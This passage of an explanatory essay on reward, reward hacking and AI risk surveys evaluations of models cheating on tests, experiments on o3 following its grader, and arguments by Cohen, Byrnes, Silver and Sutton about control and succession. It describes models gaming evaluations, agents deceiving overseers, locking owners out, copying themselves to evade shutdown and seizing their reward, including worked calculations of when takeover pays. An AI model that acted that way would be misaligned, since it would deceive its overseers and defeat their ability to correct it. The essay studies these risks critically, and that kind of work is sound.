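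Larger models also hack rewards, even without training designed to produce that behaviour. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported reward hacking by frontier models in 2025. In June 2026 it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

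The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the estimate comes from over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and that METR normally counts cheating as failure.

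| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust, but the difference between them shows how much can depend on what we count as success. The lowest figure is based on what the task designers wanted, and the highest on the score the model obtained, which roughly matches the designer-centric and agent-centric readings respectively.

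A test score isn't reward, though, because the model doesn't learn from it. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated when there was no reward to gain, so it must have cheated because of something it acquired in training. That could be a desire to please whoever is scoring it, a narrower aim such as making tests pass, or a collection of habits.

This cheating is evidence that the model wasn't pursuing the intended objective in those runs, but it doesn't establish that the model was pursuing reward. Turner's test would be whether the model prefers getting reward without passing the tests to passing the tests without getting reward, and ordinary cheating doesn't offer the model that choice.

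### A test of reward-seeking

A sharper test has to separate what earns reward from both what people want and what the model is used to doing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, ran such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores its answers.

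Højmark and colleagues trained copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Another copy's documents stated the reverse. The researchers used documents rather than instructions because a model may treat an odd claim in its instructions as false or as a sign of a test. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

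They tried this on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both saved during reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. The table gives the proportion of trials in which the model broke its promise.

| | Grader rewards completion, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
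| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version sided with the grader in 87% of trials in the first condition and 91% in the second. A model whose only goal was to finish its tasks would have broken the promise in both conditions, and one whose goal was to do what OpenAI's leadership preferred would have shown the opposite pattern. The early version followed the grader much less closely. Over training, the gap between the conditions in how often the model broke the promise grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

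The gaps are more informative than the rates, since both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty. But Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in trivial choices of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's preference for the grader over other authorities rose during training, while its preferences among the other authorities changed little, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

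This is the best evidence so far that a trained system can pursue something close to its reward, and it fits Christiano's prediction better than Turner's. It leaves part of their dispute open, because the test can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval because it expects developers to modify models that score badly. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as specific to a type of task, so a model might think a lot about graders when it writes code and very little when it chats. The o3 versions they tested lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives its released models.

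Released models may be harder to test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the contrast between grader and user directly, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. That could reflect loyalty to the user or a good guess about what the real grader would reward.

Training a model to cheat strengthens this tendency. In gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the model in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, such training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Other effects are harder to describe as pursuit of reward. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on reward hacking in production training. Højmark and colleagues cite this work as showing that a model trained on overt reward hacking also behaves worse on prompts unlike those it was trained on. If the model misbehaves even when doing so earns no reward,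 it has learned more than how to get reward.

One explanation is that cheating teaches the model that it is the sort of system that ignores what people want. Developers can weaken this effect by telling the model during training that the cheat is acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, but this doesn't always eliminate the effect. *Shallow Beliefs* tried to do the same in advance with about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but the documents did not prevent the wider misalignment.

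### Sutton's agents

The models in these experiments had all been trained on reward, so they fall under Sutton's concession about models trained to find proofs. This answers an objection he might raise, that little of this concerns agents with goals because predicting text is "not a substantive goal", as he told Patel. By the test he takes from Dennett, the late version of o3 even had a fairly clear goal in the promise experiment, since "it does what the grader rewards" predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives.

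Unlike language models, the agents Sutton wants to build would start with no knowledge of any particular world, so they wouldn't have read about graders before they met one. Some of o3's grader-following may depend on that reading, and an agent without it might not develop the same way. Sutton's agents would also keep learning from reward throughout their lives, whereas the CoinRun agent had finished training when the coin moved. A lifelong learner that ran to the wall and got no reward would begin to lower its estimate of that action's value, and might in time learn to look for coins. Sutton already expects networks to generalise badly, so he could take CoinRun as an argument for continual learning.

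Turner's argument would also apply only partly to his agents. Sutton described to Patel an agent with four parts: a policy, a value function, a way of perceiving its current state, and a model that predicts the effects of its actions. He said the model "has to include the reward as well". An agent that plans using predictions of reward is much closer to pursuing reward than a network that reward has merely shaped.

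But the addictive drug is a problem for exactly this kind of agent, because its value function helps decide which experiences it has. Continual learning corrects only the mistakes that an agent acts on. The cleaning robot that wrongly gave up on sensor covers could keep learning for years without discovering its mistake, though leaving a cover on for one afternoon would start to correct it.

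## What each reading implies about AI risk

A robot that covers its dirt sensor leaves its owner with dirty floors, which is annoying but easy to put right. Many researchers fear that a far more capable agent could cause a catastrophe in much the same way. Their argument has four premises:

1. A capable agent pursues its reward.
2. The reward that people can specify differs from what they want.
3. A capable agent finds the difference and exploits it.
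4. A capable agent expects people to try to correct it, and plans around them.

If all of these hold, people could end up with something very different from what they wanted and have no way to stop it.

The claim that a capable agent pursues its reward is the agent-centric reading taken as a fact about what the agent wants. An agent doesn't necessarily pursue the reward that defines its task. Reward defined the CoinRun agent's task, and that agent ran past the coin. The claim that the reward differs from what people want relies on the designer-centric reading, because someone's wishes are the standard for the reward. This claim is slightly stronger than the reading itself, under which the two can differ but don't have to.

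The argument needs both the agent-centric and the designer-centric claim. If we know only that an agent seeks a high return, we have no reason to think the result is bad for anyone. The designer-centric claim adds that the reward function is faulty, but without the agent-centric claim we have no reason to think an agent will exploit the fault. A robot that had come to want clean floors for their own sake would not tamper with its sensor, however badly its owner had written the reward.

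Evidence that trained systems don't pursue reward would therefore weaken this argument, but it wouldn't show that the systems are safe. Training might give an agent some other goal that conflicts with what people want, and the last two premises would apply to that goal too.

### Planning around correction

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the relationship between a learning system and its reward function as adversarial, because the system looks for any way to get high reward, including ways the designer did not intend. In one of the paper's examples, a program that plays board games tampers with the sensor that counts its score. Once it has found such an easy source of reward, it is not inclined to stop.

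The cleaning robot shows why an agent might also plan around correction. Suppose that after each hour with the cover on, there is a 10% chance that the owner finds it and switches the robot off for good. Each further hour then counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the one before, and covering returns 0.9 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) ≈ 4.7. Cleaning still returns 6, so a robot that maximises its return will clean.

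Now suppose the robot can also spend an hour locking the door before it fits the cover. It then earns nothing for two hours and 1 an hour after that, for a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Cleaning returns only 6, so the robot locks its owner out. If the lock might fail, and the owner would then switch the robot off at once, locking the door beats cleaning only when the chance of success is above 74% (6/8.1). The owner sees the robot cleaning until its chance of success passes that threshold.

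*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar scenario, in which an AI system could overwrite the part of its memory that holds its reward, much as a trained bear might realise that it can simply take the fish. If people would shut the system down when they found out, it would have to deceive them until it had a workable plan for taking over. It might even pursue its ordinary reward only to avoid suspicion. The paper presents this scenario as speculation, and it is hard to test because a deceptive agent and a harmless one would behave alike until the deceptive one saw an opportunity to take over.

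### The message and what it refers to

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes the argument most explicitly. It considers an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. When people send the agent a large reward, they mean that something about the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to work out what. It may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute this, because the agent only gets evidence that people are satisfied when a reward arrives. The agent then has a reason to take control of how its reward reaches it, so that the reward keeps coming regardless of the state of the world.

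Even a designer who judged the world perfectly and always sent the matching reward would leave the agent with the same two explanations. Both fit everything the agent has seen, so the ambiguity doesn't depend on the agent being stupid or malicious.

We can work out when the cleaning robot would investigate. Suppose it has never covered its sensor, and it considers two hypotheses: that its reward depends on the floor, and that its reward depends on the sensor reading. To find out which is true, it can spend an hour fitting the cover and another hour seeing what happens. If the reward depends on the reading, the robot leaves the cover on, for a return of 9. If the reward depends on the floor, the robot gets nothing for two hours and then goes back to cleaning, for a return of 0.81 × 6 = 4.86. Cleaning without the test returns 6, so the test pays if the robot gives the sensor hypothesis a probability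 above

(6 − 4.86)/(9 − 4.86) ≈ 0.28

With a discount factor of 0.99, the same calculation gives about 0.03. A far-sighted robot should run the test even if it thinks the sensor hypothesis is probably false, because losing two hours barely reduces its return.

This ambiguity leads to disaster only under several assumptions. The agent must think of the unwelcome hypothesis and must not start out almost certain that it is false. The agent must lose little by running the test. It must have some way to seize control of its reward, and it must be able to defeat people who try to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the paper, defends the last two on the grounds that an agent with internet access has a huge range of possible actions, and that people would find it no easier to beat than AlphaGo is at Go.

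An agent with a covered sensor, or its equivalent, could still use extra resources to make an interruption less likely. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as competition for resources such as energy, in which a sufficiently advanced agent would leave people with no energy to grow food. Writing for The Decoder, the researchers conclude that deploying such an agent would "likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

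### Objections to the argument

One objection is Turner's claim that trained agents generally don't pursue reward. Cohen was asked about it in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and also about whether evolution offers a reassuring comparison. The paper's agent plans by predicting what will bring it reward, so the conclusion applies more directly to the agents Sutton wants to build than to most networks trained today.

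Another objection is that designers could build an agent that plans by judging every possible future with its current reward function, as Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. If a robot considered rewriting its reward function to give a reward of 1 every hour whatever it did, it would judge that plan by its current function and see no gain in it.

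Judging everything by the current reward function removes the agent's reason to rewrite the function, but not its reason to cover the sensor. Covering the sensor changes the function's input, and the unchanged function still gives 1 an hour. Unless the designer guards against it, this approach can also give the agent a reason to resist repairs, because a repaired function would lead it to do things that score badly under the current one. An ordinary reward-maximiser can have a similar reason. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical agent that is supposed to learn whether people want rocks or diamonds, but gets more reward by altering its own reward function and avoiding the correction.

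Cohen and colleagues discuss five other ways to avoid the problem and have concerns about all of them. One is myopia, making the agent care only about the near future. This would work for the cleaning robot, which prefers cleaning to covering whenever its discount factor is below 0.6. But an agent that short-sighted would also neglect useful projects whose benefits come much later. Another is to have the agent imitate people. It would then have no reward to seize, but on Sutton's view it would also have no way to find out whether it had acted well. The remaining three are risk aversion, inferring a goal from people's behaviour, and quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random from a set of fairly good actions instead of taking the best one.

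### Silver and Sutton's proposal

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems trained on human data are approaching a limit, and that the next generation will learn mainly from their own experience. They object that the reward in current practice usually comes from an expert who judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates.

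Silver and Sutton want "grounded rewards" instead, which measure what happens in the world. An expert might judge a cake recipe by reading it, but a grounded reward would depend on whether someone who ate the cake found it tasty. A science agent's reward could depend on carbon dioxide levels, and a language tutor's on exam results. They list dozens of other candidates, including profit, crop yields, energy consumption and "likes".

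No single signal of this kind would produce a general assistant that does what its user asks. They therefore suggest a reward function that selects and combines signals according to the user's goal. If the user types "improve my fitness", the function might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user also reports how satisfied they are, which the system uses to adjust the combination.

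In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of two signals. Suppose a fitness agent gets 1 for each thousand steps its user takes in a day and 1 for each hour of sleep. It can recommend either of two routines:

| Routine | Steps | Sleep | Reward with weights 1 and 1 | Reward with weights 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20,000 | 5 hours | 25 | 40 |
| Moderate | 10,000 | 8 hours | 18 | 42 |

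The agent first recommends the hard routine. The user complains of exhaustion, the system raises the weight on sleep to 4, and the agent switches to the moderate routine. Silver and Sutton call this a bi-level optimisation. At the lower level, the agent learns to maximise the weighted signals. At the upper level, the system chooses weights that lead to better feedback, so a little human feedback can steer a lot of learning that involves no human.

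This scheme is designer-centric, although one of its authors is the best-known defender of the agent-centric reading. Silver and Sutton write that user feedback can help "identify and correct any misalignment", and a reward function can be misaligned only with something outside it. If reward were simply the agent's goal, the original weights of 1 and 1 could not have been a mistake. The scheme is structured like Sorg, Singh and Lewis's method, in which a program keeps adjusting the agent's reward function to obtain more of the designer's reward.

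A footnote in the chapter gives an agent-centric description of the same system, in which the user's feedback is the agent's one true reward and the weighted signals are something the agent constructs to help it earn that reward. But feedback is also a proxy, since a user may be happy with a coach who tells them they don't need to exercise.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking could make agents harder to interpret. But they also see safety advantages, such as that an agent that keeps learning could notice when its behaviour causes distress and change that behaviour. They apply this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI system that turns everything into paperclips because its reward depends on how many it makes. In their view, people would show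 concern well before the Earth's resources ran out, and the system would adjust the reward. They compare this with how people revise the goals they set each other when someone exploits them, and add that, as with people, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also expect the physical world to slow AI progress, since even an AI-designed drug needs trials that take time.

### Byrnes's objections

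Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of agents like these, agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents are the likely future of AI, but he thinks their plan for controlling them would fail. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) considers what a very capable agent would do if given the fitness reward. It could force the user to exercise forever under threat of death, and stop them from switching it off. It could move the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or drug the user to increase their hours of sleep. An AI Spanish tutor with five years to raise an exam score could copy itself, steal money to pay for better teaching, or bribe the examiner.

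He thinks feedback doesn't solve this, because an agent that wants good feedback can also get it by force. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says he doesn't claim to have the answers, but suggests a system whose overall goal was human well-being would change course as soon as its paperclips began to upset people. Byrnes asks what code would give it that goal. If the code counts signs of happiness and distress, the agent can score well by altering the people who produce them.

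He makes a similar point about the two levels. If the system chooses weights for a hundred signals, and every possible choice would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, a clever way of choosing doesn't help. He calls the set of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He gives examples to support the claim that every choice is terrible, but doesn't prove it. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues makes it plausible that almost any useful weighting can be hacked in principle, but the result wouldn't necessarily be deadly.

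The fitness example shows a further weakness in the feedback loop, and the danger differs between Silver and Sutton's two descriptions of the system. With weights of 1 and 1, the agent prefers the hard routine by 25 to 18. If it judges the future by those weights and expects a complaint to change them, it has a reason to prevent the complaint. If its goal is good feedback instead, it has no reason to keep the old weights, but does have a reason to get good feedback by any means available.

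Byrnes mainly objects to relying on trial and error. He thinks it works well and will keep working for some time, but will fail once agents can plan well enough to treat their developers' intervention as another obstacle. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its developers to switch it off may hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere.

If he is right, success so far is weak evidence about what happens later. The agents would become steadily more useful and profitable, and then the method for correcting them would suddenly fail. Warning signs might not help much, because developers would train away the clumsy attempts at deception they noticed and conclude that they had solved the problem.

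Byrnes also explains why he expects these agents to be ruthless even though today's language models mostly seem kind. A language model gets most of its habits from imitating human text. An agent that learns from reward can observe people standing in queues and still have no wish to join one, unless doing so gets it something it already wants. Most people do have that wish, which Byrnes attributes to social instincts in the brain's own reward function. Nobody yet knows how to program those instincts, but he has been trying to and thinks a solution probably exists.

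### The replies under his post

One commenter on the post wrote that someone sympathetic to Silver might agree that the problem is real and that the chapter doesn't solve it, but argue that researchers will have time to work through it before any AI system can do irreversible damage. On that view, alignment is an ordinary engineering problem. Byrnes replied that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution until somebody finds one, and that continuing the research programme makes no sense if there isn't one.

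Another commenter objected to the example of forced feedback, arguing that an agent still forming its values is too weak to force anyone to do anything, and that a clumsy attempt would earn it negative feedback. If it later turned on its users, the cause in the commenter's view would be how its values generalised, not a flaw in the reward. Byrnes compared this objection to saying that AlphaZero would learn early on that losing its queen is bad and so never discover a good queen sacrifice. A powerful learner keeps exploring and revises its early lessons.

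Byrnes's comparison is fair for a sacrifice that an agent can try many times in practice games. But an agent can't safely practise overpowering its users, so to attempt it, the agent would have to expect success without having experienced it. His account of the drug that people refuse to try shows that an agent may never take such a step. He accepts that generalisation matters in these cases, where an action is irreversible or the agent deliberately avoids it. But he thinks an agent that is ruthless because ruthlessness seems right to it is as dangerous as one that is ruthless for the sake of reward.

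A longer exchange was about whether reward hacking might hold back progress and so force companies to solve it. A commenter imagined a million AI researchers whose papers look good to people but don't work. AlphaZero became superhuman at games whose rules left almost nothing to exploit, but most useful work isn't like that. If agents can't become very capable until someone solves reward hacking, it will be solved before they become dangerous.

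Byrnes replied that companies can easily get around this by giving a person a reward button and telling them to press it only when they are sure the work has succeeded, for instance when the money is in the bank. People can judge a result without knowing how to produce it, just as they can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The method would produce a profitable agent and would keep working until the agent could seize the button.

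He doesn't think the button would work for AI safety research, because people in that field disagree for years about which arguments are sound, and the agent would learn to produce convincing ones. The commenter thought AI systems could do much of this research, because checking a solution is usually much easier than finding it. The commenter called this the biggest point of disagreement. It affects whether people could use moderately capable agents to make stronger ones safe.

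Another participant in the discussion was less worried about motives, arguing that an AI system at around human level might still do useful work despite bizarre goals if people limited what it could do and kept resetting its memory so that it never learned how to beat their defences. This participant accepted that the agent pursues a bad goal and disputed only that it can plan around correction. The approach would be hard to combine with Silver and Sutton's proposal, since their agents are supposed to remember and keep learning for years.

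### Treating the reward as evidence

Designers could instead build an agent that doesn't take its reward function literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the function a designer writes as evidence of what she wants. The agent infers the objective she meant by considering the situations she had in mind when she wrote the function. This approach deals with the designer's limited abilities, whereas Singh and colleagues asked which reward a designer should give an agent with limited abilities.

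In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava, which she never thought about. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight into the lava.

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a reward function if it leads to good behaviour, by her true objective, in the environment she was thinking of. If w* stands for the weights in her true objective and w̃ for the weights she wrote down, the probability of her choice is

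P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β E[w* · φ])

Here φ (phi) records how much of each kind of terrain the robot crosses when it follows w̃ on the training map, and β (beta) measures how good she is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each possible w* is, given the w̃ she chose. The training map has no lava, so the lava entry in φ is 0 whatever she wrote. The robot therefore learns a good deal about dirt and grass from her choice, but its beliefs about lava don't change.

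The robot then has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose the true weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. A direct route earns −4 plus the weight of the one lava square it crosses, and a detour earns −8. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximised its average reward would cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case instead. In that case the direct route earns −4 − 10 = −14 and the detour still earns −8, so the robot takes the detour.

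They tested the method on small simulated maps and counted how often the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the simplest version, where the robot could tell the types of terrain apart, the method reliably kept it out of the lava. The method also helped in a version designed to resemble reward hacking, in which lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. The robot headed for the target on which both sensors agreed.

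In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw measurements for each square and no label for lava. The method still worked well when Alice's reward depended directly on those measurements. It did worse when her reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find a reward function over the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, and work out how much to trust it.

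Applied to the cleaning robot, this approach starts from the same ambiguity as Cohen and colleagues' argument but reaches the opposite result. The owner never tested the robot with a covered sensor, so she may have meant to reward either clean floors or clean readings. Cleaning is worth 6 on both hypotheses. Covering the sensor is worth 9 if she meant the readings and 0 if she meant the floors. Cleaning has the better worst case, so the robot cleans. The results differ because this robot pursues whatever the owner meant, using the reward function as one clue to that, rather than trying to collect a signal.

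Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. A robot that plans for the worst avoids everything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold, and they expect it will often need to go back and ask the designer. The method must solve a planning problem repeatedly, which is slow even on small maps. The true objective also has to be among those the robot considers. If it isn't, more evidence may only make the robot confident about a wrong one. Their model of human error is also simple, whereas real designers make systematic mistakes.

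The method also depends on someone being able to program an agent to reason this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote the planner themselves, so they knew what its goal was. A developer who trains a large network with reward can't be as sure, because the network may learn to pursue high scores from its grader instead of inferring what the grader was meant to measure.

### Each reading on its own

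The agent-centric reading alone isn't enough to judge whether an agent is dangerous to others. A squirrel that empties a bird feeder and an agent that takes the world's energy both succeed under that reading. They differ in what they get reward for, how much they can do, and whether other people need what they take.

Almost any agent, whatever its reward, can use more resources to secure that reward. Whether this makes the agent dangerous depends on how powerful it is, how far ahead it looks, and whether it does better by taking resources than by trading for them. The cleaning robot, for example, had the same reward function throughout, but it locked its owner out only when it looked far ahead and had a good enough lock. It cleaned when its discount factor was 0.5 or when she was likely to catch it.

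The designer-centric reading doesn't determine how serious the designer's error is. A robot whose reward leaves out the kitchen may still clean the rest of the house well. Marklund and colleagues argue that misspecified objectives can lead to catastrophe, but they grant that reward hacking isn't necessarily catastrophic. They also point out that people want to use such objectives despite the risk because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Whether the agent develops a new drug or does something monstrous depends on what else the reward takes into account and what the agent can do. A boat that circles in a video game and an agent that blacks out a country both fail their designers, and how much worse the second failure is depends on the effects of the blackout.

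## What each reading implies about succession

An agent that locked its designers out could keep whatever it took, and researchers who warn about such agents consider this a disaster. Sutton expects machines to gain much of the world's power, but he thinks people should welcome the change. He calls it succession, the passing of power and resources from humans to AI systems or to humans who use AI to augment themselves. In *AI Succession*, a 2023 talk recorded for a conference in Shanghai, he argued that people should prepare for it rather than fear it. He explained his reasons to Patel two years later.

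### A prediction in four steps

Sutton's argument has four premises:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

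He concludes that succession is inevitable. In a 2025 interview with IBM, he put the chance of human-level AI at 25% within five years and 50% within fifteen, but his argument doesn't depend on these dates.

The argument doesn't depend on reward either. Someone who rejects the reward hypothesis could accept all four premises, and so could someone who expects superintelligence to come from language models. If power passed to augmented humans, the succession might not involve a machine with a reward function.

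The conclusion is also only a prediction, so a person can accept it and still dread the outcome. Patel accepted every premise and the conclusion but remained worried. Sutton said that succession could turn out well or badly. He was trying to be realistic about what will happen before asking how people should feel about it.

The weakest premise is that the most intelligent beings gain power. Humans' dominance over other animals supports it, but the most intelligent people in a country rarely govern. McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which Sutton uses, leaves out the wealth, strength and allies that governing requires.

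Who gains power also depends on what the intelligent beings want. Suppose a cleaning robot is so good that a thousand households hire it, and it wants only what its owner wants. The owner collects the fees and decides how to spend them, so she gains the power. She would lose that power only if the robot came to want something else and she could no longer overrule it. Sutton's premise therefore needs an unstated assumption about the goals of intelligent machines.

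Sutton also seems to regard the lack of central control as something people must defend. In a Singapore lecture reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he urged his audience to resist calls for centralised control of AI, because central authorities might abuse their power or slow everything down. Urging this would have little point if nobody could impose such control. At a 2023 conference in Toronto, he discussed the question with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, the speakers agreed that history has had unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can matter. If so, succession may be likely, but calling it inevitable goes too far.

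### Why Sutton welcomes it

Sutton has separate reasons for thinking well of succession. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he would count creating intelligence as a great success in that effort. He also asks people to look beyond the human point of view to the history of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets produced life, and life is now producing designed beings.

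He told Patel that most interesting things have so far come from replication, which means making copies without really understanding them. Parents produce intelligent children this way. Designers who understood intelligence could change it deliberately, and the minds they designed could then design others.

This may not describe the agents Sutton wants to build. A designer can understand a learning algorithm perfectly and still know little about what a network has learned over years of experience. Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that people will copy a trained robot and let the copy keep learning. By his own definition, that is replication if nobody understands what they are copying. Even if the distinction holds, designed things aren't necessarily better, since chemists understand nerve gas far more fully than parents understand their children.

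It is also odd to attribute approval of the change from replication to design to the universe, when it is Sutton who values that change. He said earlier in the same interview that nothing is better or worse without a goal, and he doesn't claim that the universe has one.

He thinks people can choose to see AI systems as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or see them as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship doesn't settle the matter, since Nazis were human too, and we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis. He was also concerned that entities people don't fully understand might gain this much power so quickly.

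Sutton answered that most people have little control over the world now, and certainly none over nuclear weapons. He thinks the present situation is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel replied that a Russian in the 1900s might have said the same about the tsar, but should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks offered before supporting them. Humanity's poor record is a reason to want something better, but it doesn't show that any particular successor would be better, just as having dirty floors doesn't give an owner a reason to want a robot that covers its dirt sensor.

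Sutton also warned people against feeling entitled to always get their way because they were here first. He would rather people worked towards local goals, for their own lives and families, because attempts to decide the whole future lead to conflict. But a bad succession can threaten local goals too, such as a mother's goal of keeping her children safe, even though she isn't trying to control the universe.

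Patel compared the problem to raising children. He said parents can teach their children to be honest and to refuse to take part in harm, but shouldn't plan for their son to become president and their daughter to run Intel. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but thought parents can still give their children a good education. Sutton then suggested the principle that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, which he called very important.

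### Voluntary and inevitable

A change can be voluntary at each step and still be hard to stop. Suppose that in some country, AI-run firms start with 1% of all wealth and grow by 10% a year, while human-run firms grow by 2%. Customers choose freely between them. After 61 years, the AI-run firms hold half the wealth, even though the human-run firms have more than tripled in size and nobody has taken anything from them.

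Sutton may have something this gentle in mind. When an investor at Sequoia Capital asked him in 2026 whether humans would become irrelevant, he said he didn't think that was true at all and he expected the world to become more exciting for them. But in the invented country, people who never wanted to deal with an AI-run firm would still see the human share of wealth fall from 99% to 50%. They would also have a much smaller say in how the country was run, though nobody had asked for their consent.

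So it matters whose consent Sutton requires. If everyone has to agree, a single refusal can stop succession, so it is far from inevitable. If only buyers and sellers have to agree, everyone else must accept the result. Either version rules out the takeovers in the previous section, since a robot that locks its owner out of her house acts without her consent.

### Citizens, servants and children

In Toronto, Sutton asked why AI systems should always share human goals. Rifat reports that Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones and questioned who should have the authority to define them. People with different goals manage to live together, and he thinks AI systems could join them on similar terms, sometimes more as citizens than as tools. People and machines would not have to be perfectly aligned, just as people are not perfectly aligned with each other. He also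 thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

Sutton made an exception for some systems, such as self-driving vehicles. But a developer can train a car by reinforcement learning, and the car then has a reward function in the same sense as a more general agent. If having a reward were enough to make a system a citizen, the car would qualify. Sutton must be relying on some further difference, perhaps in how intelligent the system is or how many different things it can do.

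In the interview with IBM, he prefers to compare AI systems to children who will eventually become independent. Parents set rules and demand obedience, but they also show kindness and fairness, and the child takes on these values. He expects AI systems to learn human values the same way, and warns that if people treat them as enemies, they may have every reason to resist.

But children are born with a reward system that evolution gave them, which probably helps them take on their parents' values. The designer of an AI agent has to supply an equivalent, and Byrnes's technical objection was that nobody yet knows how. Designers therefore have more to do than the parents in Sutton's comparison.

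In his public talks, Sutton extends the same idea to politics. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes his alternative as "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) says the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and recommends meeting AI with courage, pride and a sense of adventure.

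Agents with different goals can cooperate, but whether the cooperation lasts depends on how much each side could gain by force. Suppose trade with its neighbours is worth 5 to an agent, and seizing what they own would be worth 20 if it worked and nothing if it failed. The agent does better to trade as long as its chance of success is below 25%. An agent that keeps growing stronger will eventually do better by seizing, unless it also cares what happens to its neighbours. Sutton himself predicts that the most intelligent beings will keep gaining power, which would make this kind of cooperation unstable.

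Byrnes makes the point with a historical example in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Europeans who came to the Americas could have gained by trading with Native Americans, but they gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had. Byrnes was answering a talk in which Sutton asked whether fear of AI systems that don't exist yet comes from the systems themselves or from people's suspicion of "the other". Byrnes thinks Native Americans would have been right to be suspicious of the Europeans. He also notes that Sutton already predicts what future AI systems will be able to do, so Sutton could reason about their motives too.

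Sutton went further in a 2025 keynote, reported in the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), where he claimed that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it. Even if some of them do, we can't judge from their motives whether the danger is real.

Agüera y Arcas raised a different objection to the fear. He told the Toronto audience that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and that people who expect it are thinking of intelligence in terms of dominance and hierarchy. Sutton agreed and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance. But people hunted the moa and the passenger pigeon to extinction without setting out to do so. A successor could do similar harm without wanting to dominate, by using what people need.

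Byrnes doesn't think superior ability has to end this way. Working adults could kill their pets and their frail retired parents and take their parents' property, but they don't want to, because they like having them around. A superintelligence that cared about people could run the world and still leave it a good place for them. Byrnes accuses Sutton of considering only two options, building superintelligence as fast as possible or preventing it forever with a global dictatorship, and of ignoring a third, which is to work out how to make it care about people before building it. Byrnes thinks this false choice would explain how Sutton can accept a serious risk of human extinction while denying that he argues for it. He says Sutton is deeply wrong but doesn't want everybody dead.

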